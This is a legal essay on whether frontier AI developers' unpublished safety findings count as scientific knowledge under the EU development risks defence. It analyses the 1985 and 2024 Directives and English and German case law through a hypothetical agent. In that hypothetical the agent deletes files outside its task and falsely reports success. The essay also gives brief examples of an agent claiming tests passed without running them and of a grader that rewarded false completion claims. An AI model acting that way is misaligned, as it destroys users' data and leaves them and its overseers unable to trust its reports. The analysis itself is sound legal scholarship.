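# Frontier AI developers' unpublished safety findings and the state of scientific knowledge in product liability

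## Product liability and what developers know

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product must compensate anyone the product harms. Its best-known cases concern drugs, cars and asbestos. In many legal systems, a producer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the producer took every care. Some of these systems make an exception, which European lawyers call the development risks defence, if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

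The exception suits a world in which most science is done outside the producer's company, in universities and journals, where a court can find it. But frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, carry out much of the research into how such models fail and keep part of the results private. A court dealing with a harmful AI product may therefore have to decide whether a result that only the defendant has seen counts as part of the scientific knowledge of the time. It may also have to decide whether a company that produces much of that knowledge should be able to rely on gaps in it to avoid liability.

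### Fault and defect

If a bottle of mineral water explodes in a customer's hand, the customer can recover damages under negligence law only by proving that the bottler was careless, for instance that it inspected its glass less thoroughly than a prudent bottler would have. Under strict liability, which means liability without fault, the customer need only prove that the bottle was defective and that the defect caused the injury, even if the bottler inspected its glass carefully.

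The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) required member states to write strict liability for defective products into their national law. Under the directive, a producer is liable for damage that a defect in its product causes, even if the producer was careful. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the producer presents it, its foreseeable uses and when it went into circulation. According to the preamble, only liability without fault can fairly divide the risks of modern technological production.

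California's courts had reached the same position two decades earlier, for a simpler reason. They wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of injuries because the people who suffer them are powerless to protect themselves. The California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), a case about asbestos, illustrates how strict liability differs from negligence. If a manufacturer's own tests show no danger but other scientists have found one, the manufacturer might reasonably trust its tests and give no warning. It would then escape a negligence claim but still be strictly liable, because the scientific community knew of the danger. The manufacturer in this example knows less than the scientific community, whereas an AI developer is likelier to know more, which makes for a harder case.

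Even after the injured person has proved damage, defect and causation, the producer can avoid strict liability under the 1985 Directive by proving one of six defences. It can show, for example, that it never put the product into circulation, or that the defect arose only because the product had to comply with mandatory regulations. Under the development risks defence, the producer must prove that scientific and technical knowledge, when the product was put into circulation, "was not such as to enable" anyone to discover the defect. The wording concerns whether the defect could be discovered, so a plea that nobody knew how to fix it is a separate argument.

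### Why knowledge comes back in

It may seem odd to hold producers liable without fault but excuse them when they could not have discovered a defect. Tennant and Van Heerden's *Product Liability in an Age of Development Risks* traces this combination back to the thalidomide disaster. Between 1957 and 1961 the drug, sold among other things for morning sickness, caused deformities in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. Its maker had not tested it on pregnant animals. Such tests were not usual, because people believed that drugs did not cross the placenta. Public pressure led to a draft directive in 1976 that explicitly excluded any defence for undiscoverable defects. The European Parliament and others objected that this would burden industry too heavily. After years of deadlock, the Commission struck a compromise that included the defence but let each member state opt out of it, though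 most have kept it.

One argument for the defence is about insurance. A producer that knows one kettle in fifty thousand will fail can include the cost of those failures in the price, but it cannot do this for a danger nobody suspects. Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the European Court of Justice on the leading case, defended the rule on roughly these grounds, arguing that producers should bear quantifiable risks but that development risks cannot be quantified. The other argument is that producers would hold back new products if later discoveries could make them liable for old ones.

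The strength of the second argument is doubtful. The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, examined the defence in 2004 and recommended keeping it, arguing that it lowered the risks of innovating and pushed firms to acquire up-to-date knowledge. But the institute also found no evidence that innovation had suffered significantly in countries or industries without the defence. And a person injured by an undiscoverable defect is no better able to bear the loss than anyone else.

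Jane Stapleton, a product liability scholar whom Tennant and Van Heerden quote, makes the more basic objection that knowledge rarely comes in the form "this product is defective". Somebody has to be curious enough to infer the defect from separate pieces of information. If a court demands unlimited curiosity of producers, the defence never succeeds. If it demands only reasonable curiosity, it is asking whether the producer behaved reasonably, which is the negligence test that strict liability was supposed to replace. Stapleton sees no logical stopping point between the two. Her objection matters most where a company had the means to find a defect and never used them.

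In the United States, knowledge of the risk became relevant again mostly through cases about missing warnings. The California Supreme Court reasoned that nobody can warn of what is unknowable. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction, the claimant has to prove that the risk was known or knowable, whereas in Europe the producer has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. This difference could decide a case when the producer holds the key documents.

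### Four things called knowledge

Lawyers and judges use several notions of knowledge in these disputes, and they are easy to run together.

Actual knowledge is what the defendant in fact knew. FindLaw's *Knowledge*, a legal dictionary entry, defines it as direct and clear awareness, but also gives a looser sense, which is awareness of information that would make a reasonable person inquire further. The looser sense matters in a research organisation, where staff may have a worrying graph on file long before anyone would call the problem a defect. Another difficulty is whose awareness counts as the company's, since an engineer's note can sit in an internal channel and never reach the people who approve a release.

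Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a defendant as knowing, whatever it actually knew, because it could or should have found out. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-1205. Products Liability* (2023) combines actual and constructive knowledge in one question for negligence juries: did the defendant know, or should it reasonably have known, that the product was dangerous? A company may be held to the knowledge of a reasonable company in the trade or, in some American strict liability cases, of an expert in the field.

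The state of scientific knowledge (in full, of scientific and technical knowledge) is the objective body of knowledge against which a court tests the development risks defence, regardless of what the defendant knew. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice took it to include the most advanced research, provided that the knowledge was accessible. Christopher Hodges, a writer on product liability, distinguishes scientific knowledge, which consists of tested explanations of how things behave, from technical knowledge, which is the ability to apply those explanations, for instance in a test that reveals a flaw. On his reading, the defence is available only if the defect was both scientifically unknowable and technically undiscoverable.

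"State of the art" has the least settled meaning of the four terms. It ordinarily means the most advanced safety technique or knowledge in a field. American lawyers have used it for the custom of an industry, for the safest technology in commercial use, and for technology at the edge of science. In *Anderson* it means evidence that a risk was neither known nor knowable with the science available, which brings it close to the European defence. The Judicial Council of California (2011) used it similarly, for the risks that a manufacturer should have known of from scientific knowledge. So a developer that claims to have met the state of the art may mean that it did what its competitors do, or that nobody could have done better. Only the second claim resembles the development risks defence.

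The same facts can give different results for actual knowledge, constructive knowledge, the state of scientific knowledge and industry custom. Suppose two academics publish a paper showing that agents trained in a certain way tend to delete files. A developer that trains its agents this way never reads the paper, and no company in the industry screens for the problem. The developer has no actual knowledge of the problem, but it probably has constructive knowledge, since a diligent company would follow the research on its own product. The paper is part of the state of scientific knowledge. Yet if "state of the art" means industry custom, the developer has met it.

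In most product cases, a company knows only some of what a diligent company would know, and a diligent company knows only some of what is known to science. An objective test makes sense in these cases because it stops a producer from benefiting from its own ignorance. But when a frontier AI developer's researchers find something that no outsider has seen, the developer's knowledge on that point is ahead of published science. A court that disregards what the developer knew may then be disregarding the best evidence in the case.

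### What developers find and keep

The findings in question are fairly mundane documents, and they come from several kinds of work.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or behave dangerously in order to find its weaknesses. A red-team report might record that testers gave an agent a vague instruction to tidy up a disk, and that in six of two hundred runs it deleted a folder nobody had mentioned.

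Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer, to explain or predict its behaviour. A typical result would be that a certain combination of these numbers tends to appear just before the model writes something that contradicts a document it has recently processed.

Monitoring logs come from software that checks what models do while they work, both inside the company and when customers use them. One entry might show an agent's message that all the tests had passed, next to a record of its commands showing that it ran none.

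Developers also learn from incidents during training. Training reinforces outputs that score well, so a faulty grading script can teach a model bad habits. For example, a script might give full marks for two days to any message saying that a task was complete, even if it wasn't. The engineers would repair the script and write up the incident for their colleagues, but they may not know whether the model still falsely reports that tasks are complete.

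A safety finding is unpublished if the developer keeps it internal or shares it only in confidence with a contractor or public body, because outside scientists still cannot use it.

These records differ considerably as evidence of a defect. A red-team result proves that a failure is possible under conditions the testers chose, which may be far from ordinary use. An interpretability result is often only a correlation, and someone must still argue that it predicts what the product will do. The logs are closest to real harm, but many date from after release. That is too late to matter for the defence under the 1985 Directive, because the relevant moment is when the product goes into circulation. The 2024 Directive extends the period for software that the maker still controls.

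### The deleted files

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that operates a computer on its user's behalf. In a hypothetical case, a frontier AI developer puts one on sale in the European Union early in 2027. A private user asks it to clear the duplicate photographs from her laptop. The agent also deletes the originals and a folder of household papers, but reports that it has removed only the duplicates. She believes the report and keeps using the laptop, so new data overwrite some of the deleted files. She has no backup. When she discovers the loss, she has to pay a recovery firm, which can restore only some of the files.

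Given these details, her loss falls under the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the Directive that replaces the one of 1985. It covers AI software and treats the destruction of data as damage unless the data are used for professional purposes. If she could have restored everything free of charge, she might have had no material loss to claim for. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026).

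In variant A, before release, the developer's interpretability team found an internal pattern in the model that precedes this sort of behaviour, in which the agent destroys files outside its task and then reports success. The team recorded the finding in a memo, but the developer did not publish it.

In variant B, nobody at the developer knew of the pattern. Before the agent went on sale, a competitor had found it in a similarly built model of its own and had kept the finding private.

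In variant C, no one had found the pattern. The developer had working interpretability methods that would have shown it, but released the agent without running them.

The other facts stay the same. The user has proved the damage, the defect and the causal link. No outside scientist had described the pattern, and anyone who knew of it could have worked out that the agent was unsafe. The developer pleads the development risks defence. The outcome depends on whose knowledge counts, and on whether what an experiment would have shown can count as knowledge if nobody ran it.

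## European courts on research kept inside one company

In variants A and B of the deleted-files case, someone had found the dangerous pattern before the agent went on sale, but only people inside one company could have read about it. Two judgments under the 1985 Directive come close to this situation. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that knowledge counts against a producer only if it was accessible at the time. In 2001 an English judge suggested that research kept inside a company might not meet that requirement. Neither case involved a producer that knew more than had been published, so lawyers have to infer the answer from what the judges said in deciding other questions.

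### The dispute over the British wording

The United Kingdom implemented the Directive through the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which reworded the development risks defence. The Directive's test is whether the knowledge of the time enabled anyone to discover the defect. Under the Act, the producer had to prove that "a producer of products of the same description as the product in question" could not have been expected to discover it. The European Commission thought this wording turned strict liability back into negligence. It made six complaints about the Act in 1989, but had dropped all except this one when it brought the United Kingdom before the European Court of Justice in 1995.

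The two wordings lead to different results when scientists outside an industry know more than its manufacturers do. Suppose a polymer chemist publishes a paper showing that a common plastic splinters after one summer in the sun. Toy makers don't read polymer journals, and none of them tests for this. As the Commission understood the British wording, a toy maker could plead that no careful toy maker would have known. The Directive would require it to show that nobody could have known, and that defence would fail because the paper had been published.

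The British government agreed that the test was objective and maintained that its Act contained the same one. It took "objective" to mean that a court should disregard what the particular producer "actually knows or does not know" and consider what producers of that class may be expected to know. A producer's private knowledge would then be irrelevant, whether it was better or worse than everyone else's.

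In paragraph 26, the Court held that the defence concerns scientific and technical knowledge "unreservedly", including the most advanced, and not specifically the practices of the producer's industry. In paragraph 27, it rejected any test based on knowledge of which the producer "actually or subjectively was or could have been apprised". The test is the objective state of knowledge, of which the producer is presumed to have been informed. In paragraph 28, the Court added that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation, a condition the Directive does not mention but the Court thought implicit in its wording. Under paragraph 29, the producer must prove that the objective state of knowledge did not enable discovery of the defect, and nobody can plead against it knowledge that was not accessible then. The Court conceded that accessibility "raises difficulties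 of interpretation" and left these to the national courts, which could refer questions back to it.

The European Court of Justice then dismissed the Commission's action. The Act placed the burden of proof on the producer and set no limit on the knowledge to consider. It also required British courts to interpret it in conformity with the Directive, and the Commission could not cite a British judgment that had failed to do so. In paragraph 36 the Court added that the Act's wording did not suggest that the defence depended on the subjective knowledge of a reasonably careful producer following its industry's standard precautions. This remark concerns one section of the British Act, though lawyers have since quoted it as a statement about the defence in general. The producer it describes took the usual care and still knew too little.

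The Commission had sued over the wording of a law, so the case involved no product, accident or injured person. The judges therefore did not have to consider a producer whose research was more advanced than the universities'.

### One dissenting scientist and one obscure journal

Advocate General Tesauro discussed accessibility in more detail than the Court did. Mr Justice Burton later quoted the relevant paragraphs of Tesauro's opinion in the English High Court case *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001). The European judges had not expressly approved these paragraphs, but both sides in that case accepted them as the law.

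Paragraph 22 deals with a case in which nearly everyone in the field believes that a product is safe, but one researcher believes that it is dangerous. Tesauro thought that the one researcher's view was enough to end the defence, because the manufacturer no longer faces an unforeseeable risk. An isolated opinion may become the general opinion in time, as has often happened in science. "Knowledge" here therefore requires no consensus. This matters for internal research, which is often tentative. If a developer's interpretability team had written its memo over the objections of half its colleagues, those doubts alone would not have prevented the memo from counting as knowledge.

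But the scientific opinion must also have had some chance of reaching the producer. In paragraph 23, Tesauro compared two identical studies. A researcher at an American university publishes one in an international English-language journal. An academic in Manchuria publishes the other in a local Chinese-language journal that does not circulate outside the region. Tesauro wrote in paragraph 24 that it would be unreasonable to suppose that a European manufacturer was as likely to know of the second study as of the first, and that the discovery of the defect by a "brilliant Asian researcher" should not make the manufacturer liable. More generally, the state of knowledge includes all data "in the information circuit of the scientific community as a whole", subject to a reasonableness test that considers the information's actual opportunities to circulate.

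Under Tesauro's general formula, the memo in variant A does not count towards the state of scientific knowledge, because it never entered the information circuit of the scientific community. His reason for the formula was that a manufacturer cannot fairly be held responsible for a study it had little chance of seeing. That reason would not exclude the memo, because the developer's own staff wrote it.

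The Manchurian journal is now a poor example of inaccessible knowledge. Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence*, written by a scientist and a consultant at a law firm, notes that in 1997 a manufacturer had to visit a library or write away for copies, whereas anyone can now find a Chinese journal in seconds and run it through a translation tool. They conclude that producers can no longer realistically claim that they could not get hold of the knowledge. They worry instead about the volume of research. A search for measles and encephalitis that would have turned up a few hundred papers in 2000 turned up tens of thousands when they wrote, many of them unreliable.

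Their conclusion holds for published work, but search engines cannot find a memo on a company's internal server. As published research becomes easier to find, unpublished research therefore makes up a growing share of what a producer could still call inaccessible. This gives some importance to a remark that Burton J made almost in passing.

### The remark in *A v National Blood Authority*

The claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions after 1 March 1988, when the British Act came into force. According to Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001), a commentary for lawyers, this was the first English decision to review the legislation comprehensively. Doctors and blood services had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried a form of hepatitis, but no test for the virus existed until 1989, and the United Kingdom did not screen for it until 1991. The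 National Blood Authority argued that it could not have told which bags of blood contained the virus.

In paragraph 49 Burton J recorded the parties' agreement that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available to anyone, whether or not the producer had it, provided that it was accessible. He found what he called the Manchuria exception unclear. During argument he had suggested to counsel that Manchuria would be a bad example if the region were renowned for the product, "perhaps yoghurt or fabric". If the product were high technology, he doubted that anyone there would have made the discovery.

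He preferred to look at accessibility directly. He suggested that the true equivalent of Manchuria was perhaps unpublished research unavailable to the general public and "retained within the laboratory or research department of a particular company". He added that, fortunately, the issue did not arise in the case, because the blood services and everyone else in transfusion medicine had known of the risk for years.

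Burton J's comment does not bind later courts because he did not have to decide the point, and he hedged it with "perhaps". As a first-instance judge in London, he could not have bound courts in Paris or Berlin anyway. Practitioners nevertheless repeated the remark with more confidence than he had shown. Mondaq listed it among the matters on which the parties agreed and wrote that knowledge of this sort "would not be considered" accessible.

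Neither Burton J nor the commentary specified whose laboratory he meant. The "particular company" could be a rival of the manufacturer, which would follow more naturally from Tesauro's example, where the researcher and the manufacturer are strangers and the manufacturer never hears of the work. On that reading, the remark would protect the developer in variant B, whose competitor had found the pattern and kept quiet, but would have no bearing on the memo in variant A.

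The company could also mean any company, including the defendant. The wording allows this reading, since the public has no more access to the defendant's internal research than to a rival's. The developer in variant A could then admit that its own team had found the pattern before release, and still plead that the state of scientific knowledge did not enable anyone to find it.

The "general public" standard doesn't help much with the choice. Tesauro had referred to the scientific community, and many things that circulate among scientists never reach the public. Burton J probably did not intend to narrow the test, but taken literally, his phrase would also exclude a finding that a developer had shared in confidence with a government institute or a dozen contractors.

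### Disregarding the defendant's own findings

Someone who wants to keep the memo in variant A out of the case can start with paragraph 27 of the European Court of Justice's judgment. The Court excluded both what the producer could have known and what it actually knew. If the Court had meant only that ignorance is no excuse, it would not have needed to exclude actual knowledge.

Burton J took the same view. He recorded as common ground that the defence is not concerned with the conduct or knowledge of individual producers. In paragraph 76 he added that a development risk becomes a known one when knowledge of it becomes accessible anywhere in the world "outside Manchuria", not when the producer in question acquires it. He also suggested that Manchuria means a company's closed laboratory, so the developer in variant A appears to have its defence.

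German law is similar. In the German Federal Court of Justice's *Produkthaftung* (2013), an under-sink water heater exploded two days after a man bought it at a hardware store. The importer relied on the heater's official "tested safety" mark and on an inspection that had found no fault. The court rejected the defence, holding that the test is objectively accessible knowledge of the danger, regardless of what the individual producer, or a tester working for it, was able to recognise. It then sent the case back because the lower court had not properly established that the heater was defective.

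Counting the memo against the company that wrote it, but not against anyone else, is also arguably inconsistent with an objective state of knowledge. The state of scientific knowledge would then differ between two competitors on the same day. The pattern would be discoverable in variant A but might not be in variant B, even though the defendant's product might behave in exactly the same way.

Accessibility is already relative, which weakens that argument. Tesauro considered what a European manufacturer would be likely to know, and Burton J's yoghurt example depends on where a maker of that product would look. Both accepted that research can be accessible to one producer but not another, and the research most accessible to a company must be that of its own research department.

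Strict liability was supposed to spare injured people an investigation into what the producer did and why. The High Court of Justice heard about twenty days of evidence on what the blood services could have done differently, and Burton J then held that all of it was irrelevant to whether the blood was defective. A rule that makes internal findings relevant is likely to lead to more trials like this, with experts going through years of research notes. However, the producer starts this inquiry by pleading the defence, and no claimant has to use the files. Burton J wrote that negligence, fault and the producer's conduct could be left to the "(limited) ambit" of the defence. This is hard to reconcile with his agreement, earlier in the judgment, that the defence is not concerned with conduct.

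### Counting them

The dispute over the British Act shows fairly clearly why the standard is objective. The Commission feared that producers would escape liability by showing that they had taken the usual precautions and had not known of the defect. The Court answered by presuming that every producer is informed of the most advanced accessible knowledge. This presumption makes up for knowledge that a producer lacks, or says it lacks, so it is not needed when the producer was in fact informed. Using it to disregard what the developer's team wrote down before release would let the developer falsely plead ignorance, which the rule was meant to prevent.

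On this view, the Court was answering the Commission's argument in paragraph 27. "Actually or subjectively was or could have been apprised" describes the subjective test that the Commission accused the British of adopting, under which a producer's knowledge would set the upper limit of its liability. The Court rejected that limit but did not consider whether actual knowledge might add to the objective state of knowledge. This is a plausible reading of a short paragraph, though a court could reasonably prefer the literal words.

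Accessibility fits the same pattern. In paragraph 29, the European Court of Justice treated it as a condition for pleading knowledge "as against the producer". This condition protects a defendant from having to answer for a study it could not have found. A developer does not need that protection when the study is its own memo. If the memo counts as accessible because the developer had it, a court does not have to decide whose awareness is the company's awareness. The memo would count even if it sat in an internal channel and never reached the people who approved the release, because they could have read it.

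Tesauro's opinion also gives a reason for treating the two developers differently. He wrote, in a passage Burton J relied on, that a producer must bear foreseeable risks because it can protect itself against them, either through prevention, including more experimentation and research, or by taking out liability insurance. The developer in variant A could have delayed the release, added a confirmation step before deletions, or told its insurer. The competitor's finding gave the developer in variant B no additional reason to take these steps.

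Claimants would also rely on the High Court of Justice's ruling that the defence does not cover known risks. Burton J held that once accessible information shows that some bags of blood carry the virus, the producer supplies blood at its own risk, even if no test can identify the infected bags. The German Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion about reusable mineral water bottles, whose tendency to explode had long been known.

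Burton J's formulation in paragraph 74 leaves unclear whether a risk counts as known if only the defendant knows of it. He treated a risk as known where the defect "is known or should have been known" from accessible information. If the reference to accessible information qualifies only "should have been known", a defect the producer knows of is a known risk, however secret the source. If it also qualifies "is known", the information must be accessible for the risk to count as known. Paragraph 76 favours this second reading. But in paragraph 64, rejecting the blood authority's interpretation of "defect", he objected that it would leave producers with an excuse "available even in the case of risks known to the producer". He did not have to reconcile these passages, because the authority and the rest of the medical world knew of the risk in the case.

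The burden of proof does not settle whether a developer's private findings belong to the state of knowledge. The producer must prove that the state of knowledge did not make it possible to discover the defect, which seems absurd when the company itself discovered it. But the burden only determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. If private findings don't count as part of the state of knowledge, the developer may be able to meet its burden even when its own memo about the defect is in evidence.

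The memo can still count against the developer as evidence. Under the Directive, the knowledge of the time need only "enable" the defect to be discovered, which the claimants before Burton J took to mean giving an opportunity to discover it. If the interpretability team in variant A found the pattern using published methods, the memo shows that public knowledge was sufficient to find the defect. The court could then refuse the defence without deciding whether the memo itself was part of the state of scientific knowledge. This argument is weaker if the methods were also secret, or if they worked only for someone with access to the inside of the model.

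### What commentators make of it

The academic works that Burton J quoted mostly discuss risks that everyone knows about but nobody can detect in a given item. Their formulas nevertheless lead to different results when only the producer knows about the risk.

Freiherr von Marschall, a law professor in Bonn, wrote in 1991 that the test is whether accessible knowledge made it objectively possible to recognise the defect, not whether the particular producer could have done so. He was following Taschner, another German author on the Directive. The German Federal Court of Justice adopted wording close to this in *Produkthaftung*. Applied strictly, the test would exclude a secret memo, at least if "accessible" means accessible to science at large.

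In Jane Stapleton's view, the defence fails if the defect was discoverable "by someone", who need not be the producer. Hakenberg (2002), who worked at the European Court of Justice, used similar language to explain the Commission's position in the British case, which was that the defence was for defects that *nobody* could recognise. It is hard to say that of a defect the defendant's own staff had recognised. Taken literally, though, "someone" would also include the competitor in variant B, which would leave very little of the accessibility requirement.

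Christopher Newdick firmly supported that requirement, but he also thought that a no-fault regime should hold producers liable, rather than give them a defence, when they "knowingly, but without negligence" put defective products into circulation. He was thinking of quality control, where a firm knows that a few items in each batch will fail. If his reasoning applies to a firm that knows about a flaw in its whole product line, he would presumably excuse a defendant when a rival had kept the research secret, but not when the defendant had done so itself. Stoppa wanted to reserve the defence for "entirely unknown and unforeseeable risks", which on its face excludes a risk that the defendant has documented internally.

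The political history slightly favours the claimant but does not resolve the disagreement. Mildred (2005) recounts in *The development risks defence* that the Council of Europe's 1977 convention, the reports of the English and Scottish Law Commissions and the Directive's first draft all rejected such a defence. When supporters later got it into the Directive, they and their opponents were arguing about risks that were entirely unknown. In its 1979 memorandum, which Burton J quoted, the Commission warned that consumers would have to bear "the risk of the unknown" if there were no liability for development risks. Nobody in the debates Mildred described asked for protection for a producer that knew of the risk.

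A national court that wants to refuse the defence in variant A can't add an exception for producers who knew of the defect. The Court of Justice held that the Directive did not allow France to limit the defence to producers who had also met a safety duty after the product went on the market. The national court would have to interpret the existing wording, treating the memo either as accessible to the company that wrote it or as proof of what public science made it possible to discover.

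### The three variants under the 1985 text

The deleted-files claim would fall under the 2024 Directive, which words the defence differently. Under the older text, the better view is that the defence fails in variant A. Tesauro's reasons for the accessibility limit do not apply to a company's own files, and a risk that the company has described in writing is hard to call unknown. The developer has a respectable literal argument, but it depends on taking half a sentence in paragraph 27 out of a dispute about producers who were unaware of a risk, and on giving an English judge's hedged aside a meaning he may never have considered.

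In variant B the developer is in a much stronger position. A European manufacturer could at least have subscribed to the Manchurian journal, but this developer had no lawful way to see its competitor's internal research. The competitor's finding is therefore inaccessible on either reading of Burton J's remark. The developer's remaining worry is that the finding could be used as evidence. If the competitor found the pattern in a similar model by using published methods, a claimant who learned of this could argue that anyone with such a model could have found it the same way.

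In Variant C, the developer did not use an interpretability method, so there is no finding to argue about. In paragraph 20 of his opinion, Tesauro wrote that a manufacturer cannot excuse itself by showing that nobody in its industry takes a measure that available knowledge makes possible. So if the method was in the public literature and could have revealed the defect, not having run it is no defence. If the method existed only inside the company, the court must decide whether it was accessible, as with the memo. A judge who considers a company's own memo accessible to it will find it hard to say that its own software is not, particularly because that would reward a developer for not looking for defects.

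Even then, a developer with the right tool may have no reason to test for a particular behaviour. In a 1985 article that the High Court of Justice quoted, Simon Whittaker gave the example of a drug with an effect that nobody could test for, because nothing had suggested that the drug might cause it. To put itself in the same position, a developer in variant C would have to prove that nothing then known about agents of this kind suggested that one might delete files outside its task and report success.

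## The 2024 EU Product Liability Directive and a developer's own findings

The developer in the deleted-files case puts its agent on sale early in 2027, so a court would apply the 2024 Directive rather than the text that the European judges and Burton J interpreted. The EU legislators kept the development risks defence but reworded it, and they gave claimants a way to get a producer's internal documents. The new wording slightly strengthens the developer's argument that the court should disregard its memo in variant A, but the disclosure rules make the user much more likely to see that memo.

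### Which AI products fall under it

Software is a product under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), whether it runs on the customer's own machine or on the developer's servers. AI systems are among the examples in recital 13, and a company that develops one counts as its manufacturer. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Judges use them to interpret the articles but cannot let them override the articles.)

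Information is not a product under the Directive, which may exclude much of what AI systems do. The Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner concluded in his written evidence to the German parliament, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice falls outside the Directive even if the user's health suffers. An agent that deletes a folder does more than inform, and recital 13 refers to damage that software causes "through its execution". The agent's false report to the user is closer to the chatbot's advice. The developer could argue that the report caused part of the user's loss, because she believed it and kept using the laptop. A court would probably treat the deletion and the report as one malfunction, but the question is unsettled.

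The 1985 Directive still governs products that reached the EU market before 9 December 2026, but an older agent can become a new product if its developer substantially modifies it, through an update or the system's continuous learning. Where safety legislation sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also alters or increases the danger. Retraining that lets an agent delete files it could previously only read might qualify, though a bug fix rarely would.

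Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In Germany, the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. It passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new Act applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for insurance brokers.

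Austria is late in implementing the Directive. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. An Austrian user could not enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Until Austria acts, she would depend on existing Austrian law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording permits.

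### The new wording of the defence

Any "economic operator", a term that covers manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, can use the defence in Article 11(1)(e). The operator must prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The relevant knowledge is that of the time when the product went on sale or into use, or of the period during which the manufacturer still controlled it. The word "objective" and the reference to the manufacturer's control are both new.

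The European Union's legislators explained "objective" in recital 52. They wrote that courts should determine the state of knowledge by "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible" and not by "the actual knowledge of the economic operator in question". The words "accessible" and "actual" do not appear in the article itself.

Both parts of the contrast go back to the European Court of Justice's 1997 judgment in the British case. The legislators did not define "accessible" or say to whom the knowledge must be accessible, although 23 years earlier an English judge had raised the problem of research kept inside one company.

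### A minimum or a ceiling

If accessible knowledge is only a minimum, the developer is responsible for everything it could have obtained and cannot defend itself by saying that its staff never read the decisive paper. A court may also take into account what the developer found out for itself. If accessible knowledge is also a ceiling, the developer's own knowledge is irrelevant even where it is ahead of published science, and the developer in variant A can ask the court to disregard the memo.

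The view that scientific knowledge sets a ceiling on what a producer is held to know has more support in the text than it had in 1997. The Court of Justice was then answering an argument about producers who know less than science. The 2024 legislators gave a general instruction for determining the state of knowledge, and they excluded a producer's actual knowledge whether it falls short of science or exceeds it. They also left national fault-based claims untouched. A developer that knew of a danger and released the product anyway is an obvious defendant in negligence, so it may seem unnecessary to extend a strict liability rule to cover it.

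For this user, however, a negligence claim may be a poor substitute. Wagner notes that German lawyers sharply disagree about whether general tort law protects data as it protects property. He adds that the new right to obtain a defendant's documents apparently does not cover claims under general tort law, so she might be unable to get the memo that would prove fault.

The Directive's purpose favours treating accessible knowledge as a minimum. The legislators justified the defence in recital 52 by "a fair apportionment of risk", and explained in recital 42 that such an apportionment can be undermined when manufacturers know how their products work and injured people do not. If a developer could escape liability because it alone knew of a defect, it could use as a defence the same imbalance that the legislators wanted to correct. The developer would also have a reason not to publish its findings,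 since publishing them would allow them to count against it. The phrase "the most advanced level" also fits poorly with a rule under which a court ignores the most advanced knowledge in the case.

The standard is therefore better read as a minimum. A court can adopt this reading without contradicting the recital if it treats a company's own files as accessible to that company, as it could under the 1985 text. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole Union. Member states cannot legislate their own answer, because Article 3 forbids them to diverge from the Directive unless it expressly allows them to.

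### Updates move the date

Under the 1985 text, a court looked at the state of knowledge on the day the product went into circulation. The new reference to the manufacturer's control can make that date years later. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, even if it never does. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers keeps control for as long as it offers the service.

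Suppose the agent goes on sale in January 2027, a university group publishes a paper describing the dangerous pattern in March, and the agent deletes the user's files in June. The paper would have come too late to affect the defence under the 1985 Directive, but it probably defeats the defence under the 2024 Directive, because the developer still controlled the agent in March and could have repaired it before June.

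The developer might argue that proof about January is enough, because the two periods in Article 11(1)(e) are joined by "or". But recital 52 mentions only the period of control, and under Article 7 a court also assesses the product's safety as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control. The German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), ties the defence to the date for assessing the defect, so the manufacturer cannot choose between dates. If the manufacturer kept control after release, that date is the end of control.

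It is less clear when the period ends. Read literally, it continues after the accident for as long as the developer controls the agent, which may include the trial. By then the user has proved the defect, so the defence could never succeed for software that its maker can update. A court would more sensibly end the period when the damage occurs, since nobody could have used later knowledge to prevent it. This is an inference from the Directive's purpose, as the Directive contains no such cut-off.

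The later date also makes a developer's monitoring logs relevant, because most of them are created after release. By June the developer may have five months of records of deleted folders and false reports, which no outside scientist has seen. The question of whether unpublished findings count therefore covers everything the developer learns while the product is in use, as well as what it knew at launch.

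A separate exemption protects manufacturers when the defect arose only after release. Article 11(2) removes this exemption where the cause is software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The legislators did not limit the development risks defence in the same way, so AI developers can still plead it. Claimants may cite recital 32, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm. But that recital explains how to assess a defect. Reading it as a bar to the defence would abolish the defence for most AI products without the special procedure that Article 18 requires.

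### What the German bill and Gerhard Wagner add

In the German government's bill, the defence applies if the defect could not be recognised according to the objective state of science and technology. The provision does not contrast this standard with actual knowledge, so a German judge would have to take that contrast from recital 52. The general part of the explanatory notes describes development risks as defects that became recognisable only later. The government also explains there that liability should rest mainly with manufacturers because they are usually best able to avoid defects, and many can still do so after release. This reasoning does not support excusing a manufacturer that had already identified the defect.

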